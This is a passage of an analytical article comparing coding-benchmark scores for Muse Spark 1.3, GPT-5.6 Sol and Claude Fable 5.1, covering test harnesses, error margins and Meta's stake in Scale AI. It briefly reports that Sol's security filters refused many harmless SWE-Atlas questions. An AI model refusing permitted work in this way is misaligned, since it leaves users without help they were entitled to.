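Comparing Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 is safer, because Anthropic tested both. Fable 5.1 scored 1.4 points lower, or about one and a half tasks, so the two were practically level. Anthropic's score for Opus 5 was about five points below the leaderboard's. If the same difference applied to Fable 5.1, it would score between 72% and 73% on the leaderboard, about three points behind Muse Spark 1.3 and close to Sol. This is a rough guess, since nobody knows whether the same adjustment applies, but it shows that differences in testing could account for most of the eight-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Muse Spark 1.3.

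Anthropic also objects to the grading. When it reviewed Fable 5.1's failures, it found that the model had handled some ambiguous tasks more thoroughly than they required, for example by raising errors for invalid inputs. It argues that the hidden tests often fit one reference solution and reject others that are equally valid or more rigorous.

This conflicts with Datacurve's statement that the tests accept any correct behavior, but the disagreement may be about what counts as correct. Suppose a task asks for a function that averages a list of numbers but doesn't mention empty lists. The reference solution might return zero, and the model's solution might raise an error. Both are reasonable, but a test that expects zero would reject the model's solution, and the task description would be as much at fault as the test.

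The objection is plausible, but it doesn't justify adding points to Fable 5.1's score. Anthropic describes reviewing only its own model's failures. Sol and Muse Spark 1.3 may have lost points in the same way, and we would need a similar review of their failures to know whether Fable 5.1 lost more. Anthropic also has an interest in explaining away a poor result. It included DeepSWE in the summary table for Opus 5 in July, but left it out of Fable 5.1's and reported the score further down.

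DeepSWE therefore gives some support to Wang's comparison with Fable 5.1. Muse Spark 1.3 may well be ahead at this kind of programming, and nothing in these scores suggests that it is far behind.

### Later scores

Newer models have since passed 75.4, at least in their developers' own tests. These are the figures LLM Reference gives for models released after Muse Spark 1.3:

| Model | Score | Who ran the test | Date recorded (2026) |
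|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, xhigh effort | 74.1 | Datacurve | 22 September |
| Muse Wonder, max effort | 78.8 | Meta | 12 October |
| Muse Wonder Full, max effort | 79.0 | Meta | 12 October |
| Gemini 4 Argon, highest effort | 77.9 | Google DeepMind | 17 October |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.3 | Anthropic | 9 November |

Anthropic averaged five runs for Fable 5.2's score, as it did for Fable 5.1's 67.4, so the 6.9-point gain is easier to interpret than a gap between two companies' figures. GPT-6 Astra's 74.1 is the only score in the table that doesn't come from the model's developer, and it matches the score Opus 5 had reached on the leaderboard by early September.

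## Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Atlas: Meta's other two coding tests

Meta reports that Muse Spark 1.3 ties GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but an outside company that ran both models in the same harness found Sol almost seven points ahead. Meta also reports a 5.9-point lead for Muse Spark 1.3 on SWE-Atlas Codebase QnA, which tests how well a model answers questions about existing code. Scale AI, which makes SWE-Atlas, has not listed Muse Spark 1.3 on its public leaderboard.

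### How a Terminal-Bench task works

Each of the 89 tasks gives the model a goal and a container in which it can run commands. When the model stops or runs out of time, automatic tests check the result, and it gets credit only if every test passes.

Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) gives the example of a task in which the model must use a program called fastText to train a text classifier on a folder of Yelp reviews. The finished file must be smaller than 150 megabytes, and the classifier must reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on reviews the model has not seen. A file over the size limit earns no credit, however accurate the classifier is. The limit makes the accuracy target harder to reach, because larger classifiers are often more accurate.

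Version 2.1 dates from May 2026, when Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 tasks from the previous version. One task required a database query in PostgreSQL, but its tests were written for Spark SQL, a different dialect. Eight others allowed too little memory, time or processing power for some valid solutions to finish reliably. Every task has now been solved at least once, so a perfect score is possible in principle.

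### Where Meta's figures come from

The scores in Meta's Terminal-Bench row come from different setups. Tenten reports that Meta ran Muse Spark 1.3 in its internal framework, and IntuitionLabs traces Sol's 88.8 to OpenAI's published results. The other two scores match Meta's charts from August. Agentpedia says that in those charts, Opus 5's 86.7 came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and Muse Spark 1.2's 82.9 came from Muse Code.

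The exact tie is partly a coincidence. A score of 88.8% corresponds to 79 of the 89 tasks. Each task is worth 1.1 points, so one more success in either company's run would have broken the tie.

The runs may also have used different computing resources. GodelNumbering, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, quoted Meta's report on Muse Spark 1.1, which describes a limit of six processor cores and eight gigabytes of memory. By the commenter's count, no task in the benchmark allows six cores, and only eight tasks allow eight gigabytes. If so, the 1.1 run broke the benchmark's rules, though it's unclear how many extra tasks the model solved as a result, or whether Meta used the same limits for version 1.3.

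A listing on the official leaderboard would remove some of these doubts, because a member of the Terminal-Bench team runs and verifies the results there. The July edition had no entry for Sol or any Muse Spark model. A later edition, which the data company Snorkel AI reproduces in *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, includes Muse Spark 1.1 but not Muse Spark 1.3, Sol or Fable 5.1. Its top score is 87.4%, for GPT-6 Astra, so the two 88.8% scores in Meta's table would have tied for first.

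### Independent results

Artificial Analysis scored Muse Spark 1.3 at 85% on Terminal-Bench at xhigh effort, up from 80% for version 1.2. IntuitionLabs reports that the firm's score for the model at max effort was 86%, just under three points below Meta's own figure. Artificial Analysis includes Terminal-Bench in its Intelligence Index, but its comparison of Muse Spark 1.3 and Sol gives only their overall index scores.

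Vals AI, an evaluation company, offers a more direct comparison. It tested all the models below in the same harness, the Terminal-Bench team's Terminus 2.

| Model | Meta's table | Vals AI, in Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8 | 85.8 | −3.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 85.0 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.7 | 84.6 | −2.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, max effort | 88.8 | 79.0 | −9.8 |
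| Muse Spark 1.2 | 82.9 | 69.7 | −13.2 |

Muse Spark 1.3 trails Sol by 6.7 points here and Fable 5.1 by 6.0. A separate Muse Spark 1.3 entry without the "Max" label, presumably at a lower effort setting, scored 72.3%.

The percentages are consistent with three attempts at each task, or 267 in all. If so, Sol passed 229 attempts and Muse Spark 1.3 passed 211, a difference equivalent to all three attempts at six tasks. The gap is between one and two standard errors, depending on how much of the variation comes from the choice of tasks. Both models attempted the same tasks, and allowing for that makes the standard error somewhat smaller. The result favors Sol but isn't conclusive.

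Vals AI's Terminus 2 results look generally reliable. Five older models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, also have Terminus 2 scores in the July edition of the official leaderboard, and all five scores are within three points of Vals AI's.

But Muse Spark may score lower in Terminus 2 than in mini-swe-agent. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 76.2% in mini-swe-agent on the later edition of the official leaderboard, against 69.3% in Vals AI's test, which used Terminus 2. If version 1.3 has the same seven-point gap, it would score about 86% in mini-swe-agent, close to Artificial Analysis's result. Time limits could also have lowered its score. At max effort, Muse Spark 1.3 took about twice as long per task as Sol and used over six times as many tokens, so it was more likely to run out of time.

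Sol would probably also score higher in a harness that suited it, such as Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so applying the seven-point adjustment only to Muse Spark 1.3 would be too generous. Muse Spark 1.3 at best ties Sol on these results.

### How much room is left

A model that scores 88.8% fails about ten tasks. The top five models in Vals AI's October ranking were within three points of each other, a difference of fewer than three tasks.

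Similar scores near the top of a benchmark can hide real differences between models. GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model than Sol, scored 77.5% in Vals AI's test, about nine-tenths of Sol's score. On the first release of the harder Terminal-Bench 3.0, Terra scored 20.8%, only about six-tenths of Sol's 34.4%. A tie on version 2.1 could hide a similar gap between Muse Spark 1.3 and Sol, in either direction. Vals AI has since replaced its test with Terminal-Bench 4.0.

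### What SWE-Atlas asks

SWE-Atlas Codebase QnA has 124 questions about 11 open-source projects written in Go, Python, C and TypeScript. The questions resemble what a programmer might ask after joining a team. To answer them, the model has to read the code, build the software, run it and observe what happens.

One question on Scale Labs' public *SWE Atlas* leaderboard concerns k6, a program that tests how well a website handles heavy traffic. A developer notices that the first request to a site takes some time to connect, while later requests show a connection time of exactly zero, and suspects a bug. A correct answer must explain that k6 reuses the open connection, so later requests don't need to connect again. It must also address several other odd readings the developer mentions, some of which have unrelated causes.

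Software engineers wrote a checklist of facts for each question, averaging 12.3 items, according to Scale Labs. Three experts reviewed every item and kept only those that a majority approved. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, judges whether each item is met. The tested model gets credit only if its answer meets every item, and it fails automatically if it has changed the project's source code.

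*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) shows how strict this is. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to explain why an email service called SimpleLogin sometimes forwards replies to the wrong person. It demonstrated the fault by setting up a database, creating two contacts that shared an address and tracing four replies through the system. But it never tested a reply that matched no contact, so it failed the whole task.

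All-or-nothing scoring magnifies small differences. Suppose every question had 12 items and a model met each one independently with probability p. Its score would be

p¹².

Muse Spark 1.3 would then have to meet about 95.8% of the items to score 59.4%, and Sol about 94.9% to score 53.5%. In reality the items on one question are related, but the example shows how a gap of less than one point in the items met could become a gap of six points in the score. Scale Labs also found that longer answers tended to score better, so part of the lead may reflect thoroughness more than deeper understanding.

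### Meta's scores and the public leaderboard

The lead over Sol is the widest of Meta's three coding results, but even this could be partly due to chance. All the scores in this row are consistent with three attempts at each question, which makes the lead equal to about seven questions. On Scale's leaderboard, three attempts give a margin of error of roughly ±5 points per model, so the margin on the difference between two scores is about 7 points, though a paired comparison could narrow it.

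As of 22 October, Scale's leaderboard still had no entry for Muse Spark 1.3. It listed Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, each run at xhigh effort in its maker's own coding tool, and Muse Spark 1.1, run at xhigh in mini-swe-agent.

| Model | Meta's table | Scale's leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 59.4 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.5 | 46.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.7 | 63.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 60.0 |
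| Muse Spark 1.2 | 46.2 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | – | 42.2 |

Muse Spark 1.3 leads Opus 5 by 6.7 points in Meta's table, but would trail it by 3.8 if Meta had used the leaderboard's current figure for Opus 5. Meta's policy was to take the highest *comparable* score, so it may have excluded runs in Claude Code. Or the leaderboard may not have had the current entry when Meta made its table. Mercor's *SWE Atlas*, another leaderboard for the same questions, has a top score of 52.7%, the same as Meta's figure for Opus 5. Meta may have taken its figure from there, or the match may be chance.

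Muse Spark 1.3's lead over Sol would more than double, to 13.4 points, using the leaderboard's scores. But Sol's security filters made it refuse an unusual number of questions. Scale Labs scored those refusals as zero, reasoning that the questions are harmless and a real user would get the same refusal. This is a fair way to measure usefulness, but the zeros don't show much about whether Sol understood the code.

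Refusals can lower a score substantially. Fable 5, which had the same problem, scored 39.0%, while the older Opus 4.8 scored 57.3%. Eleven of the questions, about 9%, are explicitly about security. If Sol refused most of those in the run behind Meta's 53.5, that alone could explain its seven-question deficit. Nobody has published the number of refusals in that run.

Fable 5.1 scored 60.0%, almost the same as Muse Spark 1.3's 59.4%, even though Fable 5.1's score carries a refusal warning. This is some of the better evidence that the two models are competitive, although Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code at xhigh and Meta tested Muse Spark 1.3 at max.

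### How much the harness changes a score

Several models have scores both in their maker's own tool and in a simpler harness that works with any model. Raghavendra and colleagues compared the two on SWE-Atlas, using mini-swe-agent as the simpler harness, and the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard has similar pairs of scores, with Terminus 2 as the simpler harness.

| Test | Model | Maker's tool | Shared harness | Difference |
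|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Atlas QnA | GPT-5.4 | 40.8 | 36.3 | +4.5 |
| SWE-Atlas QnA | Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.3 | 36.0 | +4.3 |
| SWE-Atlas QnA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 30.0 | +3.3 |
| SWE-Atlas QnA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.0 | 13.5 | +2.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 | +5.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 83.8 | 80.5 | +3.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 65.8 | 73.9 | −8.1 |

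A model usually scores three to five points higher in its maker's own coding tool, probably because the company trained it to use that tool. In *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, Willison (2026) quotes Meta as saying it "co-trained" version 1.2 with Muse Code. The gain is about as large as most leads that companies advertise.

A model doesn't always score higher in its own company's coding agent, as Gemini 3 Pro's result shows. Opus 5 is another exception. On DeepSWE, it scored 65.0% in Claude Code in Meta's August chart, according to Agentpedia, but 74% in mini-swe-agent on the public leaderboard. Muse Spark 1.2 scored higher on the same test in Muse Code, with 59.3%, than in the September table, with 55.0%.

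The same model can score very differently in two tests that use the same harness. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 83.2% on the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard but 57.3% in Vals AI's test. Vals AI's Codex runs took less than half as long as its Terminus 2 runs of the same model, so Codex may have been working at a lower effort setting. The 26-point gap is larger than any difference between Muse Spark 1.3 and Sol on the coding benchmarks.

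The typical harness effect is too small to erase Muse Spark 1.3's lead over Sol on SWE-Atlas, but it could shrink that lead to a point or two if Meta's model had the more favorable setup. The effect is also too small to explain the 10.5-point gap between Opus 5's two scores.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Meta owns part of Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Atlas. Alexandr Wang co-founded Scale and led it until June 2025, when he joined Meta and Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale. Meta paid $14.3 billion, according to FlowVideo's *Meta's Post-Llama Era Begins*. Everyone who wrote the SWE-Atlas paper works at Scale. Wang relied partly on this benchmark when he promoted Meta's model.

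There is no evidence that Meta saw the questions before other companies did, or that Scale designed the test around Muse Spark's strengths. Either could have given Muse Spark an advantage. The questions are now public, so any developer could train on them. Raghavendra and colleagues screened the other two parts of SWE-Atlas for memorized solutions and found no clear sign of them, but report no such screen for Codebase QnA.

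New questions from an outside author would be a good way to check whether Muse Spark 1.3 benefited from special knowledge of Scale's questions. If it did, its score should drop more on the new questions than its competitors' scores do. Mercor has written 50 additional questions for an extended version of the benchmark, where the top score is 40.0% instead of 52.7%. That drop can't show whether Muse Spark has an unfair advantage, since the new questions may simply be harder. Testing this would require a task-by-task comparison that includes Muse Spark.

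Scale's leaderboard shows no obvious favoritism toward Meta. The original Muse Spark scored 24.2%, near the bottom, and version 1.1 is below Sol despite Sol's refusals. In July Scale doubled the number of steps that newer models could take in mini-swe-agent and named Muse Spark as one of them, but the change also covered GLM 5.2, a competitor's model. Muse Spark 1.3's improvement over version 1.2 isn't suspicious either, because it was larger on DeepSWE, a test with no connection to Scale (20.4 points), than on SWE-Atlas (13.2 points).

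### Answering questions and writing code

Terminal-Bench is more relevant than SWE-Atlas to Wang's claim that Muse Spark 1.3 is better than Sol at coding, because the model has to produce something that works. Meta's own figures show only a tie on Terminal-Bench, and Vals AI's results lean toward Sol. The SWE-Atlas Codebase QnA results favor Muse Spark 1.3, but that test doesn't involve changing a project's code, and a model that edits the code fails the question.

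Models that are better at understanding code aren't always better at writing it. SWE-Atlas has two other parts, in which models write tests or reorganize existing code. In Raghavendra and colleagues' results, GPT-5.4 was half a point ahead of Opus 4.7 at answering questions when each used its maker's tool, but more than four points behind at reorganizing code. Gemini 3 Flash answered 8.2% of the questions correctly but completed 30.3% of the test-writing tasks. Meta's table has no scores for test writing or reorganizing code, where a lead over Sol would have supported Wang's claim more directly.

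## Artificial Analysis: an independent ranking of all three models

Claude Fable 5.1 scores four points higher than Muse Spark 1.3 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and Muse Spark 1.3 scores at most one point higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.1's lead is probably real, but one point is too little to separate Muse Spark 1.3 from Sol. The firm's Coding Agent Index is a better test of Alexandr Wang's coding claim. In early September, Muse Spark 1.3 led Sol by three points on that index, almost entirely because of questions about existing code.

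### How the index is built

The index is a weighted average of nine evaluations, which Artificial Analysis runs itself under the same rules for every model. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the weights in June, and they were unchanged in version 4.1.1, which was in use when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3.

| Evaluation | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Producing professional documents and files | 20% |
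| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks in a command-line terminal | 16% |
| τ³-Banking | Customer service at a bank | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 12% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge (8% for accuracy, 4% for not making up answers) | 12% |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific problems | 8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 6% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 6% |
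| CritPt | Physics reasoning | 6% |

Artificial Analysis counts Terminal-Bench and SciCode as coding, which makes coding 24% of its index. A model that scored ten points higher on both would gain only 2.4 index points. The 24% figure slightly overstates coding's share, because some Terminal-Bench tasks are system administration or data processing.

Artificial Analysis is independent of the three companies, but all three gave it early access, so none has an obvious advantage from that. The firm tested Fable 5.1 and Sol before their release with their makers' support, and it tested Muse Spark 1.3 at max effort while only Meta's partners could use that setting.

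Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's default fallback, which sends requests that trigger a safety filter to Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Output from those two models counts toward Fable 5.1's score, but it made up only about 4% of the total, too little to explain a large lead.

GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model in the same family as Sol, grades Humanity's Last Exam, AA-LCR and AA-Omniscience, which together make up 30% of the index. Luna only checks whether an answer matches the reference answer, which leaves little room for bias toward Sol.

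### The September scores and their margin of error

On 2 September, Fable 5.1 scored 66 and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62, both at max effort. Claude Opus 5 scored 63. Sol scored 61 at max effort, the same as Muse Spark 1.3 at xhigh.

Artificial Analysis reports these scores as whole numbers without a margin of error. Rounding alone makes the comparison with Sol imprecise, since scores of 62 and 61 could be 61.5 and 61.4, or 62.4 and 60.5. The real lead could be anything from almost zero to almost two points.

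A rough margin of error can be worked out from the individual tests. An evaluation's standard error contributes to the index in proportion to its weight. Artificial Analysis runs all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks three times. For a model that scores 85%, the uncertainty from the choice of tasks is about

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 89) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points.

At a weight of 16%, that is 0.6 index points. If τ³-Banking has about a hundred tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, or 0.7 index points. These two tests alone give

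√(0.6² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.9 index points per model.

The difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 1.3 points and a 95% margin of about 2.6. The other tests would widen this margin somewhat, but it is narrowed by the models all attempting the same tasks. Fable 5.1's four-point lead is probably larger than the margin, and Muse Spark 1.3's lead over Sol is much smaller than it.

Changes in grading can also move scores by this much. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1.1 in August, with new graders and a corrected version of τ³-Banking, most models moved by less than a point. Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, the most of any model. Its score rose from 54 to 57, while Sol's rose from 59 to 61. The update therefore narrowed the gap between them by about a point, as much as Muse Spark 1.3's whole lead.

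If Wang meant that Muse Spark 1.3 was better than Sol in general, this index shows a tie.

### Where Fable 5.1 gets its lead

Differences in the published scores for individual tests account for most of the overall gap between Fable 5.1 and Muse Spark 1.3. The last column below shows each difference multiplied by the test's weight. The figure for GDPval-AA v2 is based on the assumption that 20 rating points equal one percentage point, which is the conversion the firm uses for AA-Briefcase, a similar test.

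| Evaluation | Muse Spark 1.3, max | Claude Fable 5.1, max | Fable 5.1's gain in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 44 | 67.2 | +1.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49 | 59.1 | +1.2 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (rating) | 1754 | 1853 | +1.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 86 | 91.4 | +0.9 |
| SciCode | about 59 | 62.0 | +0.2 |
| τ³-Banking | 52 | 47 | −0.7 |

The table uses Muse Spark 1.3's xhigh score for SciCode because Artificial Analysis described the science results at the two settings as roughly similar. The six rows add up to about 4.5 points, so the remaining tests must roughly cancel out.

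Factual knowledge is the largest source of Fable 5.1's lead. Fable 5.1 answered about two-thirds of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, while Muse Spark 1.3 answered fewer than half correctly. The two coding tests account for 1.1 points of the lead, or about a quarter of it. Fable 5.1 leads in coding here too, but by less than its overall lead might suggest.

Its 5.4-point lead on Terminal-Bench is close to the six points Vals AI found. Both firms used the Terminus 2 harness, so the choice of harness can't explain why both models scored six or seven points higher with Artificial Analysis. Time limits might, because Artificial Analysis gives a model at least two hours per task.

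In the firm's "Agents" category, Fable 5.1 scores about 59 and Muse Spark 1.3 about 58 when the category's two tests, GDPval-AA v2 and τ³-Banking, are weighted as they are in the index. This is good evidence that Muse Spark 1.3 is "competitive" at office and customer-service work, but not that it is competitive in everything.

### What changed from Muse Spark 1.2

Muse Spark 1.3 gained four index points over version 1.2 at the same xhigh setting, so extra reasoning effort doesn't explain the improvement.

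| Evaluation | Muse Spark 1.2, xhigh | Muse Spark 1.3, xhigh | Muse Spark 1.3, max |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-Banking | 35 | 47 | 52 |
| CritPt | 18 | 26 | 25 |
| GPQA Diamond | 90 | 94 | 94 |
| AA-LCR | 83 | 79 | 79 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 45 | 42 | 44 |

The 12-point rise on τ³-Banking adds 1.7 points to the index, about two-fifths of the gain. The benchmark comes from Sierra, which makes customer-service agents. In the telecom test that τ³-Banking replaced, a second language model played the customer, and the grader checked the state of the customer's account afterward. A model could write polite, fluent replies and still fail if it left the wrong setting on.

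At max effort, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 52% on τ³-Banking, the highest score Artificial Analysis had recorded on that benchmark. But Qwen3.8 Max and Grok 4.6 both scored 51%, and Fable 5.1, which led the overall index, scored 47%. The result shows that Meta's model had become good at this kind of work, but it is weak evidence of how well the model programs.

The four-point fall on AA-LCR is compatible with the near-perfect MRCR scores in Meta's table, because MRCR tests only retrieval. A reasoning question might ask which of three companies reduced its debt in both of the last two years. The model would have to find figures in several reports, match each to the right company and year, and compare them. Even if it retrieved every figure, a mistake in matching or comparing them would still produce a wrong answer.

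Version 1.2 may also have had little to gain from better retrieval on AA-LCR. Its low MRCR scores were on inputs of more than 256,000 tokens, and it already answered 83% of the AA-LCR questions correctly. If those questions use shorter documents, most of its mistakes on them were probably reasoning errors.

The drop may be partly noise. Four points would be four questions on a test of a hundred. Two days after Meta's release, Artificial Analysis (2026) also corrected errors and ambiguities in the test's answer keys. It is safer to conclude that Muse Spark 1.3 didn't improve at reasoning over long documents than that it got worse.

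The fall in AA-Omniscience accuracy has a different cause: according to Artificial Analysis, Muse Spark 1.3 declined to answer more often when it was unsure. Accuracy is the share of *all* questions that a model answers correctly, so declining a question lowers it as much as a wrong answer does. The hallucination rate covers only the questions the model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of those that it answered wrongly instead of declining.

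Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly without guessing, guesses on 30 others and gets five of them right, and declines the rest. Its accuracy is 45%. Its hallucination rate is also 45%, because it gave wrong answers to 25 of the 55 questions it didn't get right. If it declined 18 of the questions it guessed on, including three it got right, it would be more trustworthy with the same knowledge. Its accuracy would fall to 42%, but its hallucination rate would fall to 17%, or 10 wrong answers out of 58.

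Muse Spark 1.3's hallucination rate fell at xhigh, but its accuracy also dropped by three points. Accuracy has twice the weight of non-hallucination in the index, so the hallucination rate would have to fall by six points to offset that drop.

Muse Spark 1.3 scored 23 points below Fable 5.1 on accuracy. Its tendency to decline questions can't explain much of that gap, because version 1.2 declined less often and still reached only 45%. Fable 5.1 guesses freely, though, attempting 93.4% of the questions with a hallucination rate of 72.6%.

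### The Coding Agent Index

The Coding Agent Index is a simple average of the three coding tests in Meta's table: DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas Codebase QnA. Each model attempts every task three times, and each score is for a model paired with a particular coding tool, according to *编程智能体基准测试*, the Chinese edition of Artificial Analysis' coding-agent page. Muse Spark runs in Muse Code, Sol in Codex and Fable in Claude Code.

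The early-September scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Codex 与 Muse Code*, which compares OpenAI's and Meta's tools using version 1.4 of the index.

| Model | Coding Agent Index | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Atlas QnA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3, max | 68 | 68 | 84 | 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 65 | 69 | 83 | 43 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, xhigh | 64 | 67 | 82 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 63 | 67 | 80 | 43 |

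This is the best independent evidence for Wang's claim about Sol. One firm tested both models on the same tasks, each in the tool its maker designed for it, and Muse Spark 1.3 did better than Sol at both settings.

However, Muse Spark 1.3's three-point lead over Sol in the max-effort average comes entirely from SWE-Atlas, where it leads by nine points. Sol's refusals may account for part of the gap there, as they may in Scale Labs' results. The models are tied overall on the two tests that require them to produce something that works, with Muse Spark 1.3 one point behind on DeepSWE and one point ahead on Terminal-Bench.

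The three-point lead is within the margin of error. With 113, 89 and 124 tasks in the three tests, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, or somewhat less in a paired comparison. The lead also depends on the max setting. Muse Spark 1.3 at xhigh is one point behind Sol at max, so customers on launch day could not buy a model from Meta that scored higher than OpenAI's.

The comparison with Fable 5.1 comes from a later and harder version of the index. By mid-October, version 1.5 had replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with version 4.0. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code 与 Muse Code*, a comparison of Anthropic's and Meta's tools, has these scores:

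| Model | Coding Agent Index | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | SWE-Atlas QnA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 62 | 64 | 58 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5, max | 60 | 63 | 55 | 62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, max | 54 | 72 | 32 | 59 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, xhigh | 48 | 73 | 17 | 55 |

Fable 5.1's eight-point lead is about two standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Nearly all of it comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Fable 5.1 is 26 points ahead, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance even with only 66 tasks. On the older and easier Terminal-Bench 2.1, the two models were only five or six points apart.

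Muse Spark 1.3 leads Fable 5.1 by eight points on DeepSWE v1.1, the same gap as between the figures Meta and Anthropic published. Because Artificial Analysis ran both models, the lead no longer depends on comparing two companies' runs. But Claude Code may be a poor fit for this benchmark. Opus 5 scored 63% here with Claude Code and 74% on the public leaderboard with mini-swe-agent. If Claude Code lowers Fable 5.1's score by as much, most or all of Muse Spark 1.3's lead comes from the tools. The result can help someone choose between Muse Code and Claude Code, but it doesn't settle which model is better at programming.

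Results on the harder Terminal-Bench also weaken the case for ranking Muse Spark 1.3 above Sol. In its Intelligence Index, which uses mini-swe-agent for every model on this test, Artificial Analysis measured 39.9% for Sol and 52.0% for Fable 5.1. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 32% in Muse Code, eight points below Sol, though the harnesses differ and the gap is only about one standard error. If the Muse Spark 1.3 and Sol scores replaced their Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores in the September table, both models would average about 51, erasing Muse Spark 1.3's three-point lead.

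Coding Agent Index scores are comparable only within one version. Sol led the ranking with 80 points at its launch in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). It scored 65 in version 1.4, which had harder tests, so the drop doesn't mean that Sol got worse.

### Later versions of the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis has revised the Intelligence Index several times since Meta's release. The three models rank in the same order in every version that scores them all, but Fable 5.1's lead has grown.

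| Index version | Date (2026) | Claude Fable 5.1, max | Muse Spark 1.3, max | GPT-5.6 Sol, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | Early September | 66 | 62 | 61 |
| 4.3 | September | 53 | 48 | 47 |
| 5.0 and 5.0.1 | November | 49 | 37 | – |

Version 4.2, released on 4 September, doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%, and version 4.3 raised it to 45%. Companies can't train on questions they have never seen, so a model that had benefited from training on public test questions should have dropped in the ranking. Muse Spark 1.3 stayed one point ahead of Sol, even though version 4.3 had removed the model's best test, τ³-Banking. This is some evidence that training on the tests did not inflate its September score, the accusation Meta had faced over Llama 4.

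Different models did best on the new tests. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks, Muse Spark 1.3 ranked behind Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra. On GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long professional documents, Sol scored 28.2%, Fable 5.1 scored 26.2%, and Muse Spark 1.3 scored lower than both. The GDP.pdf and AA-LCR results suggest that Meta's model is weak on long documents, despite its MRCR scores.

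By November the gap between Fable 5.1 and Muse Spark 1.3 had grown from four points to twelve. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives Anthropic's model 49 at max effort and 50 at xhigh. Muse Spark 1.3 scores 37, below the median of 44 for models in its price range. Version 5.0 dropped GDPval-AA, where the two models had been fairly close, and added harder agentic tests, including FrontierCode 2.0 for software changes and Terminal-Bench-Science for research work. Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts for 10% of the score, so a 26-point deficit there would account for 2.6 of the twelve points.

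Harder tests can separate models that were close on easier ones, so the November gap doesn't mean the September score was wrong. Wang's description, "competitive", was compatible with a four-point deficit on version 4.1.1, which was current at the time. The later results show a larger gap between the two models on long, difficult tasks than the September index could measure.

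## Claude Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's figures and in other evaluators' rankings

Claude Fable 5.1 leads GPT-5.6 Sol on every coding and agentic test for which Anthropic published both scores, usually by a wide margin. Anthropic published these figures on 1 September, the day before Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, so they don't include Meta's model, and combining them with Meta's table can give badly wrong answers. Vals AI tested all three models under the same rules, and Fable 5.1 led Muse Spark 1.3, but that lead depends on help from other Claude models.

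### What Anthropic published

These scores come from Anthropic's system card. Higher is better in every row, and most of the scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Who tested Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Engineering and science tasks in a terminal | 55.8 | 52.3 | 37.3 | Anthropic |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research work | 52.6 | 29.0 | 22.4 | Anthropic |
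| SWE-bench Pro | Large changes to real software projects | 81.2 | 79.2 | 64.6 | Anthropic |
| CursorBench 3.2.0 | Tasks typical of work in the code editor Cursor | 73.4 | 70.0 | 67.2 | The benchmark's owner |
| FrontierSWE v2 (0 to 1) | Engineering projects that take many hours | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 | The benchmark's owner |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 31.4 | 26.9 | 19.6 | The benchmark's owner |
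| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit / full completion | Operating a computer | 77.9 / 41.7 | 75.4 / 39.6 | – | Anthropic |

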